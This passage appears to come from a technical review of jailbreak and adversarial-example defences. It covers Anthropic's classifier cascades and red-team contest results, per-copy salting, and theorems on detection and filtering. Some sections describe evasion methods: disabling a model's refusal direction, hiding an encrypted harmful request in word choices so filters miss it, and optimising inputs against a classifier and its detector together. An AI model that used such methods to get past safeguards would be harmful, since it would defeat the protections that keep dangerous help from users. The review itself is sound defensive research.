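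Success is also harder to define than for photographs, which have one correct label, because a request has many acceptable answers and a harmful answer can be more or less detailed. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each forbidden question, then turned its answers into a checklist of key facts. A language model counted how many of those facts appeared in the answer the attacker obtained. In their main test, an attack succeeded if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. The measure is rough, because some attackers scored points with very long answers that were probably much less useful than their scores implied.

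Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It considers how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. One hypothetical example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the scenario assumes no other tool could find the flaw. It would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

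A company that hosts its model can watch accounts over time, as Chen and colleagues' query detector did. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, suggests looking for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports a case in which the company acted against users rather than single prompts. These measures don't help once a model's weights are public, because an attacker can run the model privately without the classifiers.

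### Training classifiers from written rules

The "constitution" in the classifiers' name is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues use a model without refusal training to write requests and answers in every category. They translate and paraphrase these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model generate new attacks, and add harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers learn what not to block. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate more data.

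One classifier reads the prompt. Another reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Training minimises

λ · L_text + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₖ is the estimate after k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalises estimates that are far from y. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight.

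As training goes on, pₖ gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. If the estimates after each of the first three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest so far are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the alarm works in practice. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would stop the answer at the second token, so the later drop to 0.3 would make no difference.

The rest of the software also has to act on the alarm. During testing, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The fault at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

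### What each layer stopped

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions, even at half the unguarded model's level of detail. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a real product.

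To compare the layers, the researchers took a random tenth of the prompts from this contest and ran them against versions with fewer defences:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The last figure is the undetected success rate. The two classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that got past refusal training. Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the undefended model. But the contestants had written their prompts for a model with that training, so the comparison doesn't show much about how well it works against people who simply ask for something harmful. Even the undefended model gave few harmful answers, probably because contestants had changed the questions so much to get them past the safeguards.

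A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics, and covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 86% of the time with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added, so the classifiers again stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past refusal training. They increased the computation required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes is not statistically significant.

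A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, participants had an automatic grader that told them how well they were doing. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a real attack.

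### A cheap check that decides what a costlier one examines

In later tests, some attacks got past these classifiers because one checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made attacks harder but took 50% more compute to run.

To save compute, a first classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. Suppose the first uses 1 unit per exchange and the second uses 3. Checking 100 exchanges with the second alone takes 300 units. If the first screens all 100 and passes on 10, the total is 130 units, 77% of which the first classifier uses.

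The final version screens exchanges with almost no extra computation by using a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the language model has already computed. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In the example above, a probe that added no computation and sent 5.5% of exchanges on for further screening would reduce the total to about 16 units.

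The probe has to learn from labels that cover a whole exchange, although a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average its raw scores over 16 tokens and give each position in the text the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at position t and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. For scores of −2, −2 and 2, the weights are about 2%, 2% and 96%. Training therefore largely ignores the harmless opening and concentrates on the point where the probe finds harm. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

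When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, or a 33% probability of harm. With a classifier score of −1, it would be 0.65, or 66%. The classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score, but only if it is well below zero.

A cascade like this saves money but weakens security somewhat. An exchange that the probe passes as safe never reaches the classifier, much as a file that Magika misroutes may never reach the right malware scanner. If the first check missed 1% of attacks and the second missed 2% of those it received, the cascade would miss about 3%. Two alarms with the same miss rates that each checked everything and failed independently would miss only 0.02%. The developer can reduce the number of missed attacks by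 setting the probe's threshold low, since a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check. The probe also keeps checking as the answer grows, so it may later catch an attack it missed at first.

The probe and a separate classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts collected earlier, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found a similar benefit from variety when models grade other models' answers. Attacks on a small Gemma model succeeded 73.8% of the time, but a vote among seven models of different types cut this to 19.3%.

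Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. This is plausible if the attacker can only send prompts, but the advantage probably depends on keeping Claude's weights secret.

### How much better the new system is

The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested against paid attackers. A jailbreak counts as serious if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives. Cost is relative to the first system.

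| System | Attack queries | Serious jailbreaks | Per million queries | Cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

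According to Anthropic, the final system uses about 1% as much computing as it takes to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

The evidence for better security is weaker. At the third system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, so finding one doesn't show that the final system is stronger. At the first system's rate, the average would have been 3.7, but if the discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the rewards, half of the questions and the protected model between rounds.

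No contestant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the contest found some for the third, using automated tools and considerable effort. A contest in which no one finds a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073%, so most of that improvement doesn't come from the probe or the cascade. The 2025 rate was also measured per conversation, which can contain several queries, while the new one is measured per query.

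OpenAI uses a similar cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025, first use a fast filter to pick out text on a dangerous topic such as biology, then examine that text with a more compute-intensive classifier. Their own first check looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic filter may be harder to fool, since an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intent, but it sends the second classifier more harmless traffic from people who work in that field.

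### Wider alarms and weaker answers

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a cybersecurity version of the cascade. Its probe flags anything related to the topic, as OpenAI's filter does, and the probe and a classifier then jointly determine whether to block the exchange. The training data include attacks from automated red-teaming, and Anthropic weighted them towards long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is for approved users. Anthropic can therefore change the alarm for different customers without retraining the model.

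On most interfaces, a flagged cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1 goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Those tests did not try to evade the classifiers, but separate internal and external tests did. From the evasion tests, Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and it reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

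A false alarm usually leads to a weaker answer instead of none, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it considers them probably harmless. A jailbreak that moves the boundary slightly should then unblock only requests in this margin, while dangerous ones stay blocked.

Anthropic used the margin most heavily in biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost every question blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

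In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch. Amazon researchers had reported a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine programming work. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had provided little new capability. Access resumed on July 1.

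Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic says none found a universal jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran four types of automated attack on the two models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attempts. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. A company that tests its classifiers only on a stored collection of jailbreaks, as Cunningham and colleagues did when comparing the probe with other classifiers, will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

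### Making each copy different

Neither refusal training nor these classifiers are designed to stop a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model from working on another. An updated version of the 2024 review *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* lists a 2025 proposal for doing so, "LLM salting", by T. Vörös of the security company Sophos. The name comes from password storage, where a system adds a random value, the salt, to each password before hashing it, which makes precomputed tables of hashes useless. Salting a language model means altering each deployed copy so that jailbreaks prepared on another copy fail.

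Two salted language models must interpret the same requests and answer them equally well, so they will have much in common, unlike two salted hashes. Salting may stop a prompt that depends on one copy's exact weights, but it seems less likely to stop a strategy that depends on what the words mean, since every copy has learned the same language.

A convincing test of salting would imitate the 32-copy attack on MagNet. An attacker who expects a salted model could make several salted copies and test prompts on all of them. No one appears to have published such a test.

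*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) uses random changes to try to hide how a model produces refusals. Researchers had found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its activations, so anyone who has the weights and finds that direction can disable refusal. The defence replaces the activations that produce refusals with random substitutes, or aliases, and adjusts later parts of the network so that the model behaves as before. A developer could presumably give each copy different aliases, but if every copy still refuses the same prompts, a jailbreak that works on one will work on the rest.

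Variation between copies would be most useful for models that customers run themselves. When a company hosts one model for everyone, a jailbreak that works for one user works for all until the company updates its classifiers. But that single update protects every user. With many different copies, the developer would have to check that each new safeguard worked on all of them.

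## What theory says about preventing and detecting

A jailbreak may exist even if contestants fail to find one. A mathematical proof can rule out every attack, or every defence, but only for a simplified version of the problem. One result limits how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to classify the attacked input correctly. Another gives conditions under which a task must have either a defence that combines correct classification with detection or a single attack that beats all such defences.

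### A reliable alarm implies a robust classifier

An alarm doesn't have to identify what the picture shows, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that this advantage is limited. If computing time is unlimited, an alarm at most doubles the size of the changes that a defender can handle.

The proof treats the model and its alarm as one detector, which either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. If a detector is robust on 75% of images at distance ε, the theorem gives a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust on at least 75% of images at distance ε/2. This classifier works in two steps:

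1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search can't fail, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but

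d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x, where the detector never accepts an image and gives it a wrong label. The label of x′ is therefore right too.

For example, suppose a typical cat is at 0 on a number line and a typical dog is at 10. The detector accepts anything within 2 of either point and rejects the rest, so it is robust at distance 6. The classifier searches half that distance, 3, on each side of its input. If an attacker moves the cat to 3, the classifier searches from 0 to 6 and finds only cats. If the attacker moves it to 5, the classifier searches from 2 to 8 and finds both cats and dogs.

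Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect two errors but correct only one.

The converse of the theorem also holds. A defender with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. Suppose an attacker changes x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of the altered input, including the point halfway back to x. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this can't happen. The detector does raise false alarms on ordinary images near a decision boundary. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cites was right on 79% of images under changes of up to 4/255. It would give a detector that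 is robust on 79% of images at 8/255 but also labels only 79% of ordinary images correctly.

The factor of two gives detectors a real advantage. On MNIST, changing each pixel by up to half the range from black to white can turn every digit into the same grey square. No classifier can label that square correctly for all ten digits, but a detector can reject it.

The search is the slow step. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up to four steps either way, there are as many as 9³⁰⁷² images to consider, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Optimisation methods can search faster, but they aren't guaranteed to find an image that the detector accepts.

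### A check on implausible claims

This slow classifier gives a way to judge published detectors, even though nobody is likely to build it. Miller and colleagues reported detector results in 2019 that amount to 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with rejection allowed, at an L2 distance of 2.9. If those results hold, the slow classifier would be 75% accurate at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier known in 2022 reached 30%. Either the detector was an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, or the tests used attacks that were too weak.

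Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any then known. One was the detector by Grosse and colleagues that Carlini and Wagner had broken in 2017. Another was by Raghuram and colleagues, who claimed it could handle changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can often substitute a real image of another digit, which the detector ought to accept.

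Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, but Raghuram and colleagues tested an adaptive one. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 distance of 4, their detector had a 5% error rate on clean images, a 20% false positive rate and a 19% miss rate. Even if no image suffers more than one of these failures, 56% of images remain safe. The best known classifier scored 10% at half that distance, so the adaptive attack was probably far from the strongest one possible.

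The check assumes that a slow robust classifier would be nearly as surprising as a fast one. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, networks can learn to resist every attack on their training images and still fail on new images. His construction adds computation but no data. He acknowledges that this doesn't settle the matter. Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two. The best classifier he found with such a guarantee was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a detector with a guarantee was robust on 37% at up to 8/255.

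Passing the check is no evidence that a detector works. MagNet would have passed, yet Carlini and Wagner beat it every time, at an average L2 distance of 0.45. If the results of its designers' CIFAR-10 tests held for every attack up to a distance of 0.5, MagNet's clean accuracy and worst undetected success rate would imply a classifier with about 63% accuracy at 0.25. That looks unremarkable because the best classifier Tramèr lists scored 66% at the much larger distance of 0.85.

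The theorem is also about whether a harmful input exists, regardless of whether anyone can find it. Sitatapatra and Gmail's keyed layer rely on the attacker not knowing the key, so the theorem doesn't directly limit how well they can work against an attacker who lacks it. It does apply to an attacker who has extracted the key and can search freely.

### Letting the defender see the inputs first

A defender who can adapt the model to incoming inputs before labelling them may do better than Tramèr's fixed detector. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used his construction in *Two Heads are Better than One* to prove that adding rejection to such adaptation can triple the size of the changes it tolerates, but their theoretical procedure may fail to find a suitable model. A practical version was robust on 73.9% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier they cite.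 That classifier couldn't reject inputs, so a fairer comparison might be the 79% that a classifier had already reached at 4/255.

All these results apply only to attackers who make small changes, but someone writing a jailbreak can send anything. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for arbitrary inputs, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It shows that the defender must be able to reject inputs and must see them as a group. Otherwise, an attacker who finds one wrongly classified input can send it repeatedly, and each copy looks ordinary on its own. Blacklight catches repeated queries for much the same reason.

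The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier, then looks for a second one that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search. The error rate and the share of ordinary inputs rejected stay below roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures how complex the classifiers can be. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, that is about 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors. For deep networks, d is usually so large that the bound is useless. Palumbo and colleagues report that the method performed poorly against strong attacks on such networks.

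### Either a defence or an attack that beats everyone

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, also allow arbitrary inputs but limit both sides' computing power. In the version they revised in October 2026, the defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs, and keeps back a secret string that the rule uses. The attacker studies both and sends an input. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and against every attacker within the limit at least one of these must hold:

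- The model answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly.
- The rule flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones.

Sitatapatra's guard is meant to prevent attacks, and its detector is meant to detect them. A defence may rely on prevention against some attackers and on detection against the rest.

A transferable attack, in their sense, has to beat both prevention and detection. The attacker sends inputs without seeing any model, and the attack succeeds only if every defender within the limit gets many of them wrong while flagging them at almost the same rate as ordinary inputs. It is typically easy to beat prevention alone with strange inputs that nobody can label, or detection alone with ordinary inputs that nobody will flag.

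The theorem measures computing power by circuit size, the number of elementary logic operations in a circuit. Let S be the stronger side's limit on circuit size. Every classification task that a circuit somewhat smaller than √S can learn has an attack of size about S that beats every defender somewhat smaller than √S, a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker somewhat smaller than √S, or both. An earlier version of the theory had a third possible outcome, a watermark that proves who trained a model, but it is unnecessary when the gap between the two sides' limits is quadratic.

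The promised protection can be very weak. The table gives two of the settings that Gluch and colleagues work out. In each, either the attack or the defence exists:

| Setting | Attack: errors caused | Attack: change in flag rate | Defence: errors allowed | Defence: or change in flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | At least 21% | Under 2 points | Under 54% | At least 0.1 points |
| Second | At least 10% | Under 1 point | Under 25% | At least 0.005 points |

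In the first setting, a defence counts as successful if it flags 50% of ordinary inputs and 50.1% of attacks. An operator would need more than a million inputs to notice that difference reliably.

### The game behind the theorem

It isn't obvious that a task must have either an attack that beats every defender or a useful defence, which has to withstand every attack. If no attack beats every defender, then each attack has some defender who withstands it, but it may be a different defender each time.

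Suppose there are two attacks and two defenders. The first defender scores 90% against the first attack and 30% against the second, and the other defender does the reverse. An attacker who knows which defender is in use can hold it to 30%. Choosing between the defenders with equal probability averages 60% against either attack, and an attacker who mixes the attacks equally holds either defender to the same average. Von Neumann's min-max theorem guarantees such a balance point, called the value of the game, in any finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

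Gluch and colleagues set up this game so that every attacker and defender is a circuit of size about √S. The defender's score combines the chance of a correct label with the difference in flag rates. An older result shows that each side has a nearly optimal mixture of only about √S of these circuits. The mixture therefore has total size about S, which explains the quadratic gap.

If the game's value is low, the attacker's mixture keeps both parts of the score low against every small defender, which makes it a transferable attack. If the value is high, the defender's mixture does well against every small attacker. The defender publishes an ordinary trained model and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to flag the inputs that its mixture flags or those on which the mixture and the published model disagree.

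If the mixture flags attack inputs at an unusual rate, that rate reveals the attack when the coin lands heads. Otherwise, the mixture must be labelling those inputs fairly well. If the published model gets them wrong, it will often disagree with the mixture, and the rate of disagreement reveals the attack on tails. A comparison of Gmail's public and keyed models would also use the rate of disagreement.

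### A task that no efficient defender can protect

Gluch and colleagues also use public-key encryption to construct a task with a transferable attack. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each input in the task contains a public key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the value of the encrypted bit. In ordinary inputs the two bits match, so a model can learn to read the visible one.

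The attacker chooses the two bits independently, so a visible 1 may now accompany an encrypted 0, and a model that then answers 1 is wrong. Any efficient defender errs about half the time and can't flag the attack, because noticing a mismatch would require breaking the encryption. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, since he only has to encrypt a bit.

A similar trick works on any classification task. An engineer could attach an encrypted 0 to every photograph and define the task so that the correct label flips if the encrypted bit is 1. Ordinary photographs would keep their labels, but an attacker could attach an encrypted 1, which would flip the correct label. This proves that some tasks can't be defended, but not that recognising animals is one of them, because real photographs carry no such attachment.

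Other tasks have a simple defence. Suppose every whole number above some unknown cutoff is labelled 1 and every number below it is labelled 0, and the training data include 40 labelled 0 and 43 labelled 1. The defender flags 41 and 42 and answers everything else. The model can make a mistake only on those two numbers, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't cause an unflagged error.

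### Why the two theorems are compatible

Tramèr's theorem suggests that alarms add little, while Gluch and colleagues treat a working alarm as a full substitute for correct answers. An alarm has to meet different requirements in the two theorems. Tramèr's construction searches nearby images, so it requires a limit on how much the attacker can change an image. If the attacker can send anything, the search has no nearby original image to guide it. The search may also take impossibly long, whereas Gluch and colleagues count every operation.

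They also evaluate an alarm by rates. Suppose a rule flags 1% of ordinary inputs and 6% of attacks. That gap of five percentage points would satisfy either row of the table above. But 94% of attacks go unflagged, and if the model gets those wrong, the pair fails Tramèr's test on nearly every attack. A shift in rates can alert a company that watches its traffic, but it barely helps a door lock that must accept or reject a single image.

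### Questions with many right answers

The secret-coin defence requires each input to have only one correct label, so that when two answers disagree, at least one must be wrong. The argument fails for generative tasks such as writing a poem, where two good answers may have no line in common.

Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that, just below the quadratic gap, has neither a transferable attack nor an ordinary defence. Each question has a certified level ℓ, meaning that someone has carried out about ℓ steps of a calculation that can't be sped up by working in parallel. A valid answer is itself a valid question and must reach at least level ℓ + √ℓ, so a question at level 10,000 needs an answer at level 10,100 or higher. Encryption hides the level of half the questions.

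An attacker can break a published model by asking it an easy question and feeding each answer back as the next question. After a number of rounds proportional to √S, the questions pass the highest level that training with a budget of S could have reached, and the model fails. The attacker encrypts the question the model fails on, so it looks like any other encrypted question.

No fixed model can avoid this, but a defender who computes after receiving the question can. The question already contains the work needed to reach its level, so the defender only has to continue for about √S more steps. This is enough to withstand attackers with a budget of about S, whereas a fixed model trained with the same budget loses to attackers with far less. A second task gives a similar result for data, where the defender draws fresh examples after the question arrives.

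In classification, extra computation at answer time has no such unique advantage, because the defender can put the slower calculation in the flagging rule and raise an alarm when its result differs from the published model's. It is not known whether every generative task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic gap, or whether any classification task has neither at a smaller gap.

Experiments on reasoning models partly match the theory. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which two OpenAI models reasoned for longer while under attack. In one test, the attacker tried to make them answer 42 to an arithmetic problem. On tasks with clear rules, attack success often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. On harmful requests, where it can be unclear what the rules forbid, attackers kept finding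 loopholes.

The gains also depend on the attacker's access and the model's training. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made models less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning steps. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that in the OpenAI experiments on altered images, maximum reasoning reduced attack success only from 46% to 39%. Their own tests suggest that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model fairly robust.

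The constructed task can't explain these results by itself. Its defender runs a separate, verifiable calculation at answer time without using the trained model, whereas a reasoning model relies on its training throughout.

### Prompts that no faster filter can recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, every filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

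The proof hides a harmful request behind a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver squares a number r t times in a row and keeps only the remainder after division by n. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but when n is large enough, only the puzzle's maker knows the shortcut.

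The attacker encrypts a request using the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together form a string of random-looking bits, which he hides in the word choices of a harmless text, such as "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. The text looks like any other harmless prompt. The language model recovers the bits from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that must decide before it can solve the puzzle can't decrypt the request.

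Someone has to build a model that behaves this way, and Ball and colleagues accept that such a model may be contrived. They compare it to weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial until attackers exploited them. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one with more computing power than the model. Filters that rewrite prompts can also fail if the hidden message survives the permitted edits.

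Checking the model's answer doesn't always help. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the result applies only to answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. An output classifier might still catch plain instructions for making a chemical weapon, even when the prompt looked innocent.

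Anthropic's classifiers use far less computation than the model they guard, so the computation gap that the theorem assumes is realistic. But the theorem covers filters outside the model, while Anthropic's probe reads the model's own activations, which might contain traces of a hidden request that the model has decoded. Refusal training could also help, since a model that understands a hidden request can decline it. The proof doesn't rule out either safeguard, though neither is certain to work.

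### Applying the theorems to a working system

We can't tell from the dichotomy which outcome holds for recognising photographs, identifying file types or any other real task. The proof relies on choosing the best mixture from all circuits of a given size, which no engineer could list, so the theorem gives no practical way to find a defence even where one exists.

The gap in computing power is also far larger in the theorem than in the contests described so far. If the stronger side can perform 10²⁶ operations, the theorem covers opponents limited to about 10¹³, which a modern graphics card performs in under a second. A quadratic advantage over a defender with that budget would be a factor of 10¹³. In the Gmail tests, the attacker trained 512 models to the defender's one.

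The theorem's defender also publishes the model and hides only a string used for flagging, whereas Gmail and Sitatapatra's bank keep the model secret. That secrecy could make a task easier to defend than the theory suggests. How much easier depends on how well an attacker can use other models in place of the hidden one, and only tests against an attacker who knows both layers can measure that.

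## How to test two layers against an attacker who knows both

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but doesn't know that a detector protects it.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but lacks its parameters and exact training data. He trains a copy of his own and relies on transfer.

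Any useful detector should pass the zero-knowledge test, but six of the ten did much worse on it than their designers had reported. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. For example, the detector by Grosse and colleagues, which adds an extra class for adversarial images, flagged 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST. The perfect-knowledge attack evaded it every time, with changes only 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

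The limited-knowledge test is informative only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. If the zero-knowledge attack succeeds, the defence has already failed, and if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, an attacker who knows less should fail too. A keyed defence usually meets both conditions, because it depends on the attacker not having the key. The tester still has to run the perfect-knowledge attack first, because if a method fails even when the tester knows the key, its failure against a hidden key is not evidence that hiding the key helps.

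Sitatapatra's tests don't fit any of these levels. The attacker owned a network of the same design, as a limited-knowledge attacker would, but didn't try to avoid the alarm, as if unaware of it.

Carlini and Wagner also warn against testing only on MNIST, because some defences that work there fail on photographs. Sitatapatra fits this pattern, since PGD failed to transfer between its MNIST networks but got past both layers on CIFAR-10.

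### Attacking the whole system

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They first examined feature squeezing, which runs a classifier on an image and two simplified versions of it, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. One version has fewer colour levels, which erases small changes to many pixels. The other is smoothed, which erases large changes to a few pixels. Each method should therefore handle changes the other misses, much like Sitatapatra's guard and detector. In its designers' tests, the detector was right about 99.74% of images when attackers didn't know about it.

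He and colleagues first attacked each method separately, with full knowledge of the defence. Every attack in the table succeeded, so the useful measure is how much the attacker had to change the image:

| Protection | MNIST: average L2 distance | CIFAR-10: average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Smoothing | 1.29 | 0.21 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.95 |

Smoothing added nothing. Reducing the colours forced the attacker to make larger changes, but these were still hard to see on CIFAR-10. The complete detector was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. He et al. also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. The attacker needed hardly more distortion to beat all three than to beat the best one.

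They suggest that one reason is that images built to evade one detector often evaded the others as well. The attackers had white-box access, and most of the combined parts were detectors, so the results don't establish how well a keyed guard and a detector work together. The results do show why a tester can't multiply the failure rates of separate layers to get the combined rate. The tester has to search for a single image that gets past every layer.

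### When one aim undoes the other

An attack on a classifier and its detector has two aims. The usual method adds them together and minimises

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where L falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class, g is the detector's score, and λ sets how much the detector counts. The detector accepts the image if g is below zero.

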